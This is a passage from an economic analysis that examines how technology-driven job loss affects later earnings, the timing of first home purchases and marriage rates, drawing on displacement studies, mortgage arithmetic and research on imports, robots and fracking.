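In their 1992 working paper, they explained how they reached that figure. They used Pennsylvania payroll records from 1974 to 1986 and chose workers who had spent at least six years with the same firm. Between 1980 and 1986, 9,568 of these workers left their firms and 14,028 stayed. They counted a departure as part of a mass layoff if the firm's workforce had fallen more than 30% below its late-1970s peak. Six years after a mass layoff, those who had left were still earning $1,500 a quarter less than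 expected, in 1987 dollars, and their earnings had shown little sign of recovery after the third year.

Former manufacturing workers who left manufacturing altogether fared worst, earning 38% less than they otherwise would have. But those who found a job in exactly the same industry still earned 20% less. Their skills had presumably kept some of their value, so something else about the old job must have added a lot to their earnings. That could also explain why people displaced from stable occupations fell behind in Goldman's data.

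Some firms pay more than others for the same work, so displaced workers may earn less because they move to lower-paying employers. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, tested this using Washington State records of hours and earnings. They followed 3,032 long-serving workers who had lost jobs in mass layoffs between 2008 and 2010. Five years later, these workers earned 16% less than comparable people who had kept their jobs. Moving to lower-paying firms explained only about 11% of that loss. Lachowska and colleagues concluded that most of it came from losing skills specific to the old job, or from losing an unusually good match between worker and employer.

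In the hours data, nearly all of the first-year earnings loss came from working fewer hours. By the fifth year, lower hourly pay accounted for 55% of the loss. Hourly pay fell when the workers lost their jobs and then recovered very slowly, whereas Goldman found a small initial cut and a gap that widened over time. The Washington workers had spent at least six years with their employers, so they probably had more pay to lose at the outset than someone a year or two into a job.

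### Occupations that decline without layoffs

Swedish evidence conflicts most with a pessimistic reading of the April note. In *Individual consequences of occupational decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023) studied everyone who worked in an occupation before it declined, including people who never lost a job. They found that decline reduced average cumulative earnings from 1986 to 2013 by no more than 2% to 5%.

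Edin and colleagues used American government handbooks on the outlook for each occupation to find those in which US employment had fallen by at least 25% since the mid-1980s, and checked whether technology was a likely cause. They then traced Swedes who had worked in the same occupations in 1985. Compared with people of similar age, education, income and location, these workers lost about 5% of their cumulative earnings. Compared with people who were also in similar occupations and industries, they lost about 2%. The lowest-paid third within each occupation lost 8% to 11%.

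Retirements, unfilled vacancies and moves straight into other jobs can account for much of an occupation's decline. If a third of the workers in a declining occupation lost their jobs and each gave up 9% of later earnings, while the others lost nothing, the average loss for the occupation would be 3%. These numbers are invented, but the Swedish estimate could be right for the same reason, even if displaced workers lose as much as Goldman found. The revised work by Kogan and colleagues, which uses US Social Security earnings from 1978 to 2016, fits this account. More than half of the average harm from labour-saving technology came from a higher chance of leaving an employer and taking a large drop in earnings at the same time.

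Sweden also spends heavily on retraining and job placement, which may have kept losses down. That probably doesn't fully explain the result, because Edin and colleagues earlier found similarly modest, though less precise, losses in the United States. For a worker in a threatened occupation, the Swedish result is probably the better guide to the average outcome, while the April note describes the outcome for those who lose a job.

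### Why the estimates differ

A shortfall of about 8% after ten years is roughly a third of the loss in the Pennsylvania study and half of the loss in the Washington study. Much of the difference probably comes from how long people had held their jobs. Both of those studies included only workers with at least six years at one employer, long enough to build up pay that depends on knowing a particular firm. Goldman's data come from surveys that began when participants were in their teens or early twenties, and many of them lost jobs they had only recently started.

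Earnings losses also depend on the kind of layoff. Jacobson and colleagues found that among people who left firms without a mass layoff, earnings fell by only half as much and recovered within three to five years. Some of those people quit, so the figure understates the loss from an individual layoff. Still, nothing in the reports of the April note suggests that Mei and Rindels restricted their sample to mass layoffs, and the average loss across all displaced workers should be smaller than the average loss from plant closures.

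Employers' payroll reports to the state are accurate and cover huge numbers of people, but the Pennsylvania records gave neither the reason for leaving nor the worker's occupation. Workers who move to another state also disappear from the records. About a fifth of the long-serving workers who left their firms never reappeared in the Pennsylvania data, and the researchers dropped anyone who went a full calendar year without earnings. Lachowska and colleagues made a similar exclusion in their main analysis, so neither headline figure includes people who stopped working for good. With surveys, researchers can follow people across state lines and ask why a job ended, but the samples are smaller and people can misremember.

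Studies also differ in the date from which they measure the loss. In Pennsylvania, pay began to fall three years before a mass layoff, as struggling firms laid people off temporarily. By the last quarter before they left, workers were already earning about $1,000 less than expected. If the researchers had known only workers' pay in the final year before the layoff, their estimate of the loss would have been nearly 50% smaller. Event studies usually measure from the year before the job loss. If Mei and Rindels did the same, their figure of nearly 10 points could be too low for workers whose employers were already in decline.

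The choice of comparison group has the opposite effect. Lachowska and colleagues compared displaced workers with people who stayed at one firm for another seven years, a steadier career than most people have. Goldman's never-displaced workers were similarly fortunate. When the Pennsylvania researchers instead compared displaced workers with coworkers who had kept their jobs at the same firms, the estimated loss fell by about 20%, partly because the coworkers' pay had also suffered. A correction of that size would reduce Goldman's gap from nearly 10 points to about 8. It would not affect the 5-point gap between technology-displaced workers and other displaced workers, since both groups had lost jobs.

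## How job loss delays buying a home

Mei and Rindels found that people who lost jobs to technology between the ages of 25 and 35 accumulated less wealth afterwards, largely because they bought homes later. Wallace also listed a delay in household formation, which usually means moving out of a parent's home or a shared flat to live independently. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the housing result compares these displaced workers with people who were never displaced, as the marriage result does, or with people who lost jobs for other reasons.

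Wallace and Lichtenberg both wrote of a delay, and neither reported that displaced workers were more likely never to own a home. Distinguishing the two takes decades of data. If fewer displaced workers own a home at 35 but the gap has closed by 50, they bought later, whereas a gap that remains at 50 means some of them will probably never buy. The surveys could show which happened in the older cohort, whose youngest members turned 58 in 2022. The younger cohort was in its late thirties or early forties in the latest data Mei and Rindels are likely to have had, so some of what looks like a delay in that group may turn out to be permanent.

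### Why a layoff postpones a purchase

Many people who lose a job spend the money they had saved for a deposit. In a 2026 survey by the National Association of Realtors, the trade body for American estate agents, 62% of first-time buyers used personal savings for the deposit (Liezel Once, *First-time buyer share inches up as cash purchases hit record*, 2026). The median deposit was 9% of the price. On a $210,000 home that is $18,900, a little under four months' gross pay for someone earning $60,000. A few months of rent and groceries without a salary can use up most of it, even with unemployment benefits. A quarter of first-time buyers had gifts or loans from family or friends, and a layoff delays people less if they can count on that help.

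Lower pay in the next job then reduces how much a bank will lend. At a monthly interest rate of $r$, a payment of $P$ due in $k$ months is worth $P/(1+r)^k$ today. Adding up $n$ monthly payments gives the largest loan they can repay:

$$L = P\,\frac{1-(1+r)^{-n}}{r}$$

The average rate on a 30-year fixed mortgage was 7.21% on 3 December 2026, according to *Mortgage rates hold at 7.21% as Fed decision looms next week* (Liezel Once, 2026). The monthly rate $r$ is then about 0.00601 and the number of monthly payments $n$ is 360, so each dollar of monthly payment repays about $147 of borrowing. Someone who can pay $1,300 a month can borrow about $191,300.

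A borrower who puts a fixed share of her pay towards a mortgage can borrow 3% less after a 3% pay cut, because the loan is proportional to the payment. Other debts make the reduction larger, because lenders usually limit total debt payments to a share of income. If that limit is $1,800 a month and she pays $500 on a car loan and student loan, she has $1,300 left for a mortgage. A 3% pay cut lowers the limit to $1,746 and leaves her $1,246, which is about 4% less.

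American lenders also usually ask for about two years of job history, which can generally span several employers, and an explanation of any long gap. A salaried worker can often borrow soon after starting a new job, but someone who has moved into freelance or commission work usually needs a longer record before a lender will count the income. These rules probably add little delay for many displaced workers, because they need the time to rebuild a deposit anyway. The rules matter more to someone who still has a deposit and would otherwise buy straight away.

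A missed credit card or loan payment during unemployment can lower a buyer's credit score and make her mortgage more expensive. The New York Fed's *Who Is Still on First?* (2025) found that first-time buyers who took out a mortgage in 2024 had an average credit score of 734, up from 714 in 2016, so a buyer with damaged credit now competes with stronger applicants than in 2016. If a lower score raised her rate by half a percentage point, the same $1,300 a month would support a loan about $9,200 smaller, a bigger reduction than a 3% pay cut would cause.

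Some people who could get a loan may decide against one because buying a home is expensive to reverse. Sor reported that for ten years, workers displaced by technology faced a higher risk of losing work again. A buyer with a $191,100 mortgage at 7.21% on a $210,000 home repays only about $3,900 of the loan in the first two years. If she then has to sell, selling costs of 6% would come to about $12,600, and she would lose part of her deposit unless the home had gained about 4% in value.

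Owning a home can also make it harder to recover from a layoff. Taşkın and Yaman (2013), in *Homeownership and Unemployment Duration*, found that unemployed American homeowners were slightly less likely than renters to find a job. They modelled owning and job-finding together to account for hidden differences between owners and renters. The effect was stronger for people who owned their homes outright, perhaps because owners with a mortgage can't afford to turn down as many offers. Reluctance to move may also explain part of the gap between owners and renters. The Mortgage Bankers Association's *Older Homeowners, College-Educated Individuals More Likely to Leave Workforce After Job Loss* reported that homeowners were less likely than renters to move after a displacement, though that research concerned older workers.

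The Federal Reserve's *Stuck at home?* (2020) used the 2004 sample of a long-running federal household survey to estimate how much homeowners lose in earnings after a job ends. Their quarterly earnings were about $8,000 lower in the first quarter after the job ended and about $4,000 lower a year later. Homeowners tend to earn more than renters, so they also have more to lose in dollars. The losses found in these studies give a displaced renter a reason to wait, but the studies followed people who already owned homes, and none measured how many renters put off buying because they feared another layoff.

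### An illustration

This example is an illustration, not Goldman's estimate. The median price of an existing home in the United States was $415,200 in October 2025, according to NAR's *Buyers reemerge lower mortgage rates lift fall home sales* (2025). Two people earning $60,000 each could just about afford that together at December 2026 mortgage rates, but a single buyer on the same salary would have to look for a home at about half the price, $210,000.

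She would put 26% of her gross pay, or $1,300 a month, towards the mortgage. She has saved $12,900 of the $18,900 deposit and adds $500 a month, so she expects to buy in a year. Then she loses her job and is out of work for four months, during which she spends $8,000 of her savings. Her next job pays 3% less, which lowers the most she can borrow from $191,300 to about $185,600. The home still costs $210,000, so she now needs a deposit of $24,400, and on lower pay she can save only $400 a month.

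| Situation | Deposit needed | Saved when she starts earning | Monthly saving | Months from the layoff date to purchase | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No job loss | $18,900 | $12,900 | $500 | 12 | none |
| Spent savings, same pay | $18,900 | $4,900 | $500 | 32 | 20 months |
| Lower pay, savings intact | $24,400 | $12,900 | $400 | 29 | 17 months |
| Spent savings and lower pay | $24,400 | $4,900 | $400 | 53 | 41 months |

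In the third row, she goes straight into a lower-paid job. Together the two setbacks delay her purchase by almost three and a half years, slightly longer than the sum of their separate delays, because she has to replace the spent savings at the slower rate. Someone displaced from a stable occupation might be out of work for three months, spend $6,000 of savings and return to the same pay, which would delay his purchase by 15 months.

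A 3% pay cut matters this much only because she was already borrowing as much as she could. A buyer who had planned to borrow well below the limit could keep the same deposit and spend a slightly larger share of her pay on the mortgage. Choosing a cheaper home, at $204,000, would cut the delay from 41 months to 26. The data could therefore show a short delay even if displaced workers lost out in other ways, by settling for smaller homes or longer commutes.

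The example also assumes that prices and pay don't change, which makes the wait look more predictable than it is. The median price rose 2.1% in the year to October 2025, according to NAR. At that rate, the $210,000 home would go up by $4,400 in a year while she saves $4,800, so without a raise she would barely get closer to buying it. Each 1% raise adds about $1,900 to the loan she can get, so whether she catches up depends largely on how fast her pay grows. Slower pay growth over the decade after a job loss could therefore delay a purchase more than the initial pay cut does. In the earlier example of three workers on $60,000, the technology-displaced worker earned $6,000 less than the never-displaced worker after ten years. At 26% of pay, that reduces the largest loan the worker can get by about $19,100.

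Rising interest rates can reduce a laid-off worker's borrowing power more than a pay cut does. Just before the conflict with Iran began in late February 2026, the average 30-year rate briefly fell to 5.98%, Liezel Once reported. At that rate, $1,300 a month would have supported a loan of $217,300, about $26,000 more than in December. A worker who missed that rate because of a layoff lost over four times as much borrowing power from the rise in rates as from a 3% pay cut. In a year when rates fell, the delay would have helped her.

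### From a late purchase to lower wealth

Paying off a mortgage builds wealth slowly at first. In the first month of a $191,100 loan at 7.21%, about $1,150 of the $1,300 payment goes to interest and only $150 reduces the debt. Over the 41 months of the delay, an owner would have repaid about $7,000 of the loan. An owner has to make those payments to keep the house, whereas a renter who plans to save the same amount can skip a month.

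Price growth usually contributes more, because an owner gains on the whole value of the home, including the part she borrowed. If prices rise by 3% a year, a $210,000 home gains about $22,300 in 41 months, which is more than the $18,900 deposit. Borrowing also magnifies losses, so a 9% fall in the price would wipe out the deposit.

Rent completes the comparison. An owner stops paying rent but takes on interest, property tax, insurance and repairs. Her financial advantage over a renter in a given year is roughly

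$$A = R + gH - iL - cH$$

where $R$ is the rent she would have paid, $H$ the price of the home, $g$ its yearly growth, $i$ the mortgage rate, $L$ the loan, and $c$ the yearly cost of tax, insurance and repairs as a share of the price. Repayment of the loan does not appear, because it only moves her own money from the bank into the house. With $c$ at 2.5% and prices rising by 3%, owning the $210,000 home comes out ahead in the first year if a similar home would rent for more than about $1,050 a month. With flat prices, the rent would have to exceed about $1,580. The formula leaves out fees and whatever a renter could earn by investing the deposit, both of which favour renting.

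People who pay low rent, perhaps to relatives, may therefore lose little by waiting to buy. Waiting is also likely to cost less in 2026. NAR (2026) reported that the supply of homes for sale had reached 4.9 months of sales, the most in over ten years, and that buyers had more room to negotiate. If that holds prices down, renters who wait will miss out on less growth in home values.

NAR's own estimate of the cost of delay is much higher. Its chief advocacy officer said in Entrepreneur's *First-Time Home Buyers Are Now Older Than Ever* that an American who buys at 40 instead of 30 can lose "roughly $150,000 in equity", which is the value of a home minus the debt on it. On the assumptions above, the $210,000 home would add about $98,500 in equity over ten years ($72,200 from price growth and $26,300 from repayment), so $150,000 is believable for a more expensive house. But the figure is best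 read as an upper estimate of what a late buyer loses, because it doesn't subtract the interest and upkeep an owner pays or the savings a renter builds up elsewhere, and because NAR's members earn commissions on home sales.

The study *Wealth and consumption after job displacement* raises a more serious question about Goldman's explanation. It used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that follows American families over time, to compare people who had lost jobs involuntarily with similar workers. The displaced workers' wealth, including home equity, was 14% lower when they were first displaced and 18% lower at least 12 years later. Without home equity, the gaps were 16% and 23%. No single type of wealth accounted for these gaps.

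The shortfall in displaced workers' wealth grew from 18% to 23% when home equity was left out, which suggests that late home buying was not the main reason for it. For example, suppose a typical worker has $100,000, half of it in a home. An 18% shortfall in total wealth is $18,000, and a 23% shortfall in the half outside the home is $11,500. The remaining $6,500, a little over a third of the total shortfall, would come from the home. This is only a rough estimate, because the true share depends on how much of people's wealth is in housing and on how the study averaged across families.

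Both findings could be right. Goldman's result covers people who lost jobs at 25 to 35, when a first home can make up most of what someone owns, while the other study included older workers with pensions and investments to lose. The phrase "largely because" also suggests a clearer order of events than a layoff usually produces. A worker who spends $8,000 of her savings has less wealth immediately and buys a home later. If Mei and Rindels compared the wealth gap before and after accounting for home ownership, they could have attributed some of the spent savings' effect to housing. The press accounts don't describe how they separated the effects of housing and spent savings.

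The 14% gap on first displacement is also large for a job loss that has only just happened. Some workers may have spent heavily during a long search, but others probably had less money before they lost the job. British data from 1991 to 2008 give another reason to suspect this. Bedük (2023), in *Insured Privately?*, compared the risk and consequences of job loss across groups defined by home ownership and home value, and found that renters were significantly disadvantaged. If people with little wealth are more likely both to rent and to lose their jobs, a comparison made after the layoff will exaggerate the damage the layoff did.

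Dutch research deals better with that problem, though it measured moves, not purchases. *The Role of the Housing Market in Workers’ Resilience to Job Displacement* (Meekes and Hassink, 2017) used government records to study workers whose employers had gone bankrupt, so the workers hadn't been singled out for layoffs. After the bankruptcies, their chance of moving home fell by about 14% relative to the average and their commuting distance rose by about 20%, according to *How home ownership affects displaced workers’ future labor market outcomes*, a summary from IZA, the labour economics institute that published the paper. Buying a first home nearly always means moving, so the drop in moves gives some support for a delay. But it doesn't show the size of the delay in buying, because the figure covers owners who stayed put as well as renters, and a renter who moves to a cheaper flat counts as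 a move.

### The 2008 housing crash

Waiting to buy can make people richer if prices fall. American house prices dropped by roughly a quarter after their 2006 peak. If the $210,000 home in the example lost a quarter of its value over five years, it would be worth $157,500 while its owner still owed about $180,300. She would have lost her deposit and owe about $22,800 more than the home was worth. Someone who lost a job in 2006 and had to keep renting would have avoided that loss, and might have bought the same house for much less in 2012.

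The housing crash complicates the results for the younger cohort. The oldest were 26 in 2006, so few had bought at the peak or would have done so without a layoff. Many more were approaching their first purchase when they lost their jobs in the recession. Without the layoff, a 27-year-old who lost a job in 2009 might have bought at 30, close to the bottom of the market. If the layoff delayed her until 34, she missed several years of recovering prices. A delay was probably more expensive than usual for this group, so the wealth finding could partly reflect when they were young.

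Location could also make the layoff look more harmful than it was. In places where building had boomed, the crash eliminated jobs, reduced parents' home equity and made local banks more careful within the same few years. Mei and Rindels may have blamed technology for a delay that had more to do with living in Nevada or Florida. Comparing displaced workers with others in the same state and year would remove much of this effect, and leaving out job losses from 2007 to 2010 would show how much the result depends on them. A similar delay in the older cohort, whose members had all turned 35 before the crash, would be the strongest evidence against this explanation. None of the press accounts mention these checks.

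The conference paper *Is Timing Everything?* used the housing crash as a natural experiment. Foreclosures rose from fewer than 500,000 a year in 2000 to nearly 4 million in 2011, so when someone bought could matter as much as whether they bought. The researchers used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics to compare lower-income renters who bought homes at different points in the 2000s with similar households that kept renting, and with middle-income households that bought in the same periods. They measured wealth, earnings, working hours and moves in 2005, 2007 and 2009. A similar comparison for Goldman's early-career group would show whether displaced workers lost wealth because they bought late or because of the specific years they missed.

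### What a delay means in 2026

Estimates of the typical first-time buyer's age differ, so how old that buyer would be after a delay depends on the data used. In NAR's 2026 survey, the median first-time buyer was 40, a record high. The New York Fed found a median age of 33 in 2024, compared with 32 in 2016 and 35 in 2000. It used a 5% sample of American credit records and counted someone as a first-time buyer when a mortgage first appeared on their record.

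Older buyers may be more willing to fill in a long survey, which would explain the difference better than the credit records' omission of cash buyers. Cash buyers made up only 10% of first-time buyers in the NAR survey, and the median age among those who borrowed was still 38, as Liezel Once reported. The American Enterprise Institute's *NAR Says the Typical First-Time Homebuyer Age Was 40 This Year* (2025) compared the two sources and found that the average age in the credit data had fallen slightly since 2001, while NAR's typical buyer had become nine years older. JVM Lending's *Average age first time home buyer* reports that the comparison also found buyers under 35 underrepresented in NAR's sample by 17 percentage points.

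Other data are consistent with the credit records, so 32 or 33 is the better figure for the median age of first-time buyers who borrow. JVM Lending, a mortgage company, cited medians of 33 in 2024 and 32 in 2025 from a federal database of completed mortgages. National Mortgage Professional's *What's The Rookie Home Buying Age?* reported a median of 33 for 2023 from the Census Bureau's housing survey. It also quoted two Mortgage Bankers Association economists, who thought first-time buyers were probably not much older than a decade earlier.

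About half of first-time borrowers buy after 33, which is near the end of the age range in which Goldman found the delay. A layoff at 30 therefore comes while many people are still saving. If the typical age were really 40, a worker who lost a job at 27 would have 13 years to recover before the typical first purchase, and it would be harder to explain a delay by spent savings alone.

The median can stay steady even if some people are waiting longer to buy. It includes only people who bought, so those who gave up don't affect it unless they eventually buy. Displaced workers are also a small part of the market, so a delay of several years among them could leave the national figure unchanged.

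With the 41-month delay in the illustration, a borrower who would have bought at 33 would buy at 36. Her 30-year mortgage would then run until she was 66 instead of 63. When she would otherwise have finished paying, she would still have 41 monthly payments left, totaling about $52,000.

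## How job loss lowers the chance of being married

Workers in the early-career group who were displaced by technology were less likely to be married at any given age than peers who were never displaced. Lichtenberg and Wallace did not give separate results for men and women, although some theories of marriage predict opposite effects for the two.

### Later marriage, no marriage and divorce

That gap could come from later marriage, fewer marriages or more divorces. In this invented example, each row describes 100 people.

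| Group | Married at 35 | Never married at 35 | Divorced at 35 | Married at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never displaced | 60 | 30 | 10 | 68 |
| Displaced, and marry later | 54 | 36 | 10 | 68 |
| Displaced, and more never marry | 54 | 36 | 10 | 62 |
| Displaced, and more divorce | 54 | 30 | 16 | 62 |

At 35, each of the three displaced groups has six fewer married people than the never-displaced group. Counting divorced people separately already shows any extra divorces at that age, but it takes another ten years of interviews to distinguish people who will marry late from those who never will.

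If the gap persisted into the older cohort's fifties, late marriage alone can't explain it. The phrase "at any given age" may mean that it did persist, or only that Mei and Rindels compared people of the same age.

Even a short delay can produce a visible gap. Suppose that a fixed share $p$ of single people marry each year and nobody divorces. After $t$ years the share who have married is

$$M(t) = 1-(1-p)^t$$

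If 10% of single people marry each year, 65% have married after ten years. If only 9% marry each year, 61% have married after ten years, and reaching 65% takes about 14 months longer. The gap of four percentage points and the delay of 14 months describe the same difference, though the gap sounds more like people never marrying.

### Why a layoff could keep people single

The sociologist William Julius Wilson argued that in poor Black neighbourhoods of American cities, fewer young men had secure incomes as blue-collar jobs disappeared, so women had less to gain from marrying. In an earlier model by the economist Gary Becker, couples gain from marriage partly because the higher earner can concentrate on paid work while the other does more at home. That gain shrinks as the partners' earnings become more equal.

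Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019), in *When Work Disappears*, explained that Wilson's argument concerns how much men earn, while Becker's concerns how much they earn compared with women. If men's pay fell and the gap with women's pay stayed the same, Wilson would still expect fewer marriages. Becker's model also predicts that marriage becomes more common when women's job prospects get worse.

Another sociologist, Valerie Oppenheimer, put more weight on uncertainty. People choose a partner partly for the life they expect to lead together, which is hard to judge before the partner's career has settled. A 28-year-old travel agent who has just lost her job might end up in a call centre nearby or retrain as a nurse in another state. She and her boyfriend may both want to know which before they get engaged. Oppenheimer's argument mainly predicts later marriage, and it applies to women as well as men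 when both partners' careers shape the couple's plans.

Couples may also wait until they can afford a wedding or a home. How much they think they need can depend on how the people around them live. Watson and McLanahan found that low-income men were less likely to be married if they lived in a high-income metropolitan area (cited in Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2021, *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*). A pay cut could therefore delay a wedding even if the couple could still live on their income.

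These explanations all concern people who are still single. For married couples, a layoff can lead to arguments about money or force them to change who works and who looks after the children.

| Explanation | If a man loses his job | If a woman loses her job |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer men with secure incomes (Wilson) | fewer marriages | no clear prediction |
| Less gain from dividing up the work (Becker) | fewer marriages, more divorces | more marriages, fewer divorces |
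| Uncertain careers (Oppenheimer) | later marriage | later marriage, if her career shapes the couple's plans |
| Waiting to afford a home or wedding | later marriage | later marriage |
| Strain on existing marriages | more divorces | more divorces |

The predictions for women matter because many of the occupations that technology shrank, such as typist and telephone operator, employed mostly women. If Becker is right, losing those jobs should have made the women more likely to marry. As an invented example, if the share married fell by 8 points among displaced men and rose by 4 among an equal number of displaced women, the combined share would fall by 2 points, which would describe neither group.

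### Imports and industrial robots

Autor and colleagues tested the predictions for men and women separately, using job losses from import competition instead of technology. They studied 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a local labour market, as imports from China grew between 1990 and 2014. Zones whose factories made the same goods as China's lost more jobs than other zones. To separate Chinese competition from changes in American demand, they used only the part of import growth that matched China's growing sales to eight other rich countries.

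They then divided each zone's exposure between men and women according to how many of each worked in the affected industries. A rise in imports about as large as that of an average decade lowered the share of women aged 18 to 39 who were married by about 1 percentage point. A shock of the same size to men's jobs lowered it by 3.6 points, while a shock to women's jobs raised it by 2 points.

The result for women fits Becker's model. It fits less well with the idea that couples put off marriage because of uncertainty or lack of savings, since a woman's job loss should then delay marriage too. Those motives may still have affected couples, but something else outweighed them in these places.

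The decline came from fewer young women marrying. The share who had never married rose by 1.2 points, while the share who were divorced, separated or widowed fell by 0.2 points. The share living with an unmarried partner also fell by 0.2 points, so couples weren't living together instead of marrying.

Lower pay was only part of the reason local men became less likely to marry. In the zones hit by imports, more young men were neither working nor studying, and more died from drug and alcohol poisoning. The decline in marriage also seems too large to involve only men who were out of work. Men's employment fell by 1.5 points, which could account for the whole decline only if nearly two-thirds of the men left without work would otherwise have been married. In 1990 only 53% of women in this age range were married. Men who kept their jobs but earned less, or whose jobs looked less safe, probably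 became less likely to marry too.

Industrial robots are closer than imports to Goldman's subject of technology-driven job loss, but the evidence that they reduce marriage is weaker. Anelli and colleagues studied 741 commuting zones from 2005 to 2016. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the number of robots in each industry nationally. To separate advances in robotics from conditions in the United States, they used data on robots in nine European countries, much as the import study used foreign data.

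An increase of 1.9 robots per 1,000 workers, or one standard deviation, reduced men's incomes by 5.8%. Women's incomes fell by 1.6%, too small a change to distinguish from zero. For people aged 16 to 50, the effects on family life were:

| Share of people who were | Average | With 1.9 more robots per 1,000 workers | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 41.2% | 40.8% | no |
| Divorced | 9.8% | 10.7% | yes |
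| Living with an unmarried partner | 3.9% | 4.3% | yes |

The margin of error for marriage runs from a fall of about 1.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so robots may have reduced marriage as much as imports did, or not at all. Among women aged 30 and over, the fall was larger and statistically significant. In the published version (2024), Anelli, Giuntella and Stella still described the overall decline as non-significant.

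The result for divorce also needs some care. The researchers didn't have yearly counts of divorces for the whole period, so they measured how many people were currently divorced, a number that also rises if divorced people become slower to remarry. The results for births are easier to interpret. In these places, births to married women fell by 12% and births to unmarried women rose by 15%, with no change in the total.

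Employment rose in the zones with more robots, perhaps because service businesses were hiring. Families there still changed, which suggests that worse-paid work can change families even without a rise in joblessness. The increase in couples living together is also relevant to the April note, which may have counted such couples as unmarried.

Both of these studies compared places, whereas Goldman compared people, and a layoff can change who marries without changing how many people do. A woman with two suitors may choose the one who still has a job. The laid-off man's chance of marrying falls and his rival's rises, but the number of weddings in the town stays the same. Goldman's finding would then be true of displaced workers but would be weak evidence about the national marriage rate. Goldman's comparison could also understate the harm, because a factory closure may make everyone in town more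 cautious about marrying, including people who kept their jobs.

### Divorce after layoffs and plant closures

The best-known American evidence on existing marriages comes from Charles and Stephens (2004). *Job Displacement, Disability, and Divorce* compares marriages in which a spouse lost a job with marriages in which a spouse became disabled. The two events had similar long-run economic consequences, but only job loss raised the risk of divorce, which suggests that lost income is not the whole explanation.

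The risk also rose only after layoffs, and did not change after plant closures. Perhaps a layoff changes how a spouse sees the person who lost the job. Everyone loses their job when a plant closes, but when an employer dismisses one worker in ten, that worker's spouse may wonder why. It is also possible that trouble at home came first and affected the person's work, in which case the layoff caused little of the harm.

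Job loss in a shrinking occupation resembles both a plant closure and an individual layoff. Typists aren't to blame for the word processor, but an office that cuts its typing pool from ten to six still has to choose which four leave. If the pattern from plant closures holds, technology should cause fewer divorces when it eliminates a whole department than when a manager chooses who goes.

Divorce can also affect only people who were married when they lost their jobs, and many 26-year-olds were not. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40% of the early-career group were married at the time, and that job loss raised the share of those marriages ending within ten years from 25% to 30%. With no remarriage, the share of the whole group who were married would fall by only 2 percentage points. A much larger gap would have to come mainly from people who were single when they lost their jobs.

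### Higher pay without more marriages

If lower earnings keep men from marrying, higher earnings should lead more of them to marry. Melissa Kearney and Riley Wilson tested this in *Male Earnings, Marriageable Men, and Nonmarital Fertility* (2017) using the fracking boom, which brought well-paid work to places that happened to sit above shale containing oil and gas. They followed 2,044 local areas between 1997 and 2012 and predicted each area's new production from its geology, so that local choices about whether to allow drilling would not distort the comparison. They left out North Dakota and Montana because so many workers had moved to the oilfields there.

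Each additional $1,000 of predicted production per resident raised the average earnings of men without a college degree by 4.4%. It also led to about six more births a year per 1,000 women aged 18 to 34, of which 3.6 were to married women and 2.4 to unmarried women. The share of women who were married did not rise, and the estimated effect on marriage was close to zero and, if anything, slightly negative.

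The boom may have been too small to show up in marriage figures. Even in the areas with the most fracking, predicted production peaked at about $500 to $600 per resident, which implies a pay rise of only about 2% for the average man. But the extra births show that people noticed the money and changed their plans. Kearney and Wilson also compared 2000 with 2011, in case marriage was slow to respond, and again found no increase.

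The Appalachian coal boom of the 1970s had a very different effect from the fracking boom. Rising energy prices sharply increased men's earnings in coal-mining areas. Kearney and Wilson estimated that a 10% rise in earnings there reduced the share of women aged 15 to 34 who had never married by 9.6%. Births outside marriage fell by about a quarter. In the fracking boom, a 10% rise in earnings was associated with 12.4% more births outside marriage and no clear change in the share who had never married.

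Kearney and Wilson thought that social norms might explain the contrast. In the 1970s a couple with more money and a baby on the way usually married, but by the 2000s many no longer felt they had to. Kearney and Wilson also pointed out that fracking raised women's pay by about half as much as men's, which in Becker's model would offset part of the effect on marriage. They added that fracking jobs may be so demanding that the men who take them become less attractive as husbands. The published version, Kearney and Wilson (2018), also reported more births but no increase in marriages.

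These results count against a simple version of the earnings explanation, in which marriage rises and falls with men's pay. In a later passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Would higher male earnings drive a marriage boom?* (2023), Kearney wrote that they cast doubt on the idea that improving men's economic position "will necessarily increase marriage rates". But she and Wilson had written in their paper that men's declining prospects could still have caused the earlier fall in marriage. Restoring men's pay might not reverse that fall once having children outside marriage had become normal.

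Changing norms can't be the whole answer, because the import study runs to 2014 and found that marriage responded to lost jobs. Losses may matter more than gains. A man who earns more during an oil boom knows the boom may end, so he gains money but little security, while a man whose trade is disappearing loses both. This would fit Oppenheimer's emphasis on careers better than an account based on this year's pay, although the rise in marriage after women lost factory jobs is still hard to explain with her theory.

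The contrast between coal and fracking also raises the question of whether job loss affected marriage equally in Goldman's two cohorts. The older cohort reached the usual marrying age in the 1980s and 1990s, when more couples expected to marry before having children. If marriage depended more on a steady job in those decades, the older cohort could account for most of the reported gap, and the finding would apply less well to the 2020s. Separate results for each cohort would show whether this is the case.

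### Marriage before the layoff

Marriage can also affect a person's working life. A worker with a spouse and a mortgage may be less willing to join a risky start-up. After a layoff, someone whose spouse covers the rent can hold out for a better job, which may pay more and be more secure. Employers may be reluctant to dismiss people with families. These effects would make married people more common among workers who were never displaced, even if layoffs had no effect on the chance of marrying.

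The resulting gap could be large. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 workers aged 26, 400 are married and 600 are single. Over the next year, 10% of the married workers and 15% of the single ones lose their jobs. Married people then make up 31% of those who lost their jobs (40 of 130) and 41% of those who kept them (360 of 870). This gap of more than 10 points exists before the layoffs have affected anyone's relationship.

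The best remedy would be to follow only people who were unmarried in the year before the layoff and count how many married in each later year. A separate comparison could follow those who were already married and count divorces. Together, these comparisons would remove the gap in the example and show whether displaced workers were marrying late, never marrying or divorcing. They still would not account for other differences between people who are laid off and people who aren't, such as a drinking problem or poor health, that affect both work and relationships.

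Marriage also became less common between the two cohorts for other reasons. The share of American women aged 18 to 39 who were married fell by almost 17 percentage points, from 53% in 1990 to about 36% in 2014. Autor and colleagues attributed only 2.4 points of that decline to Chinese imports.

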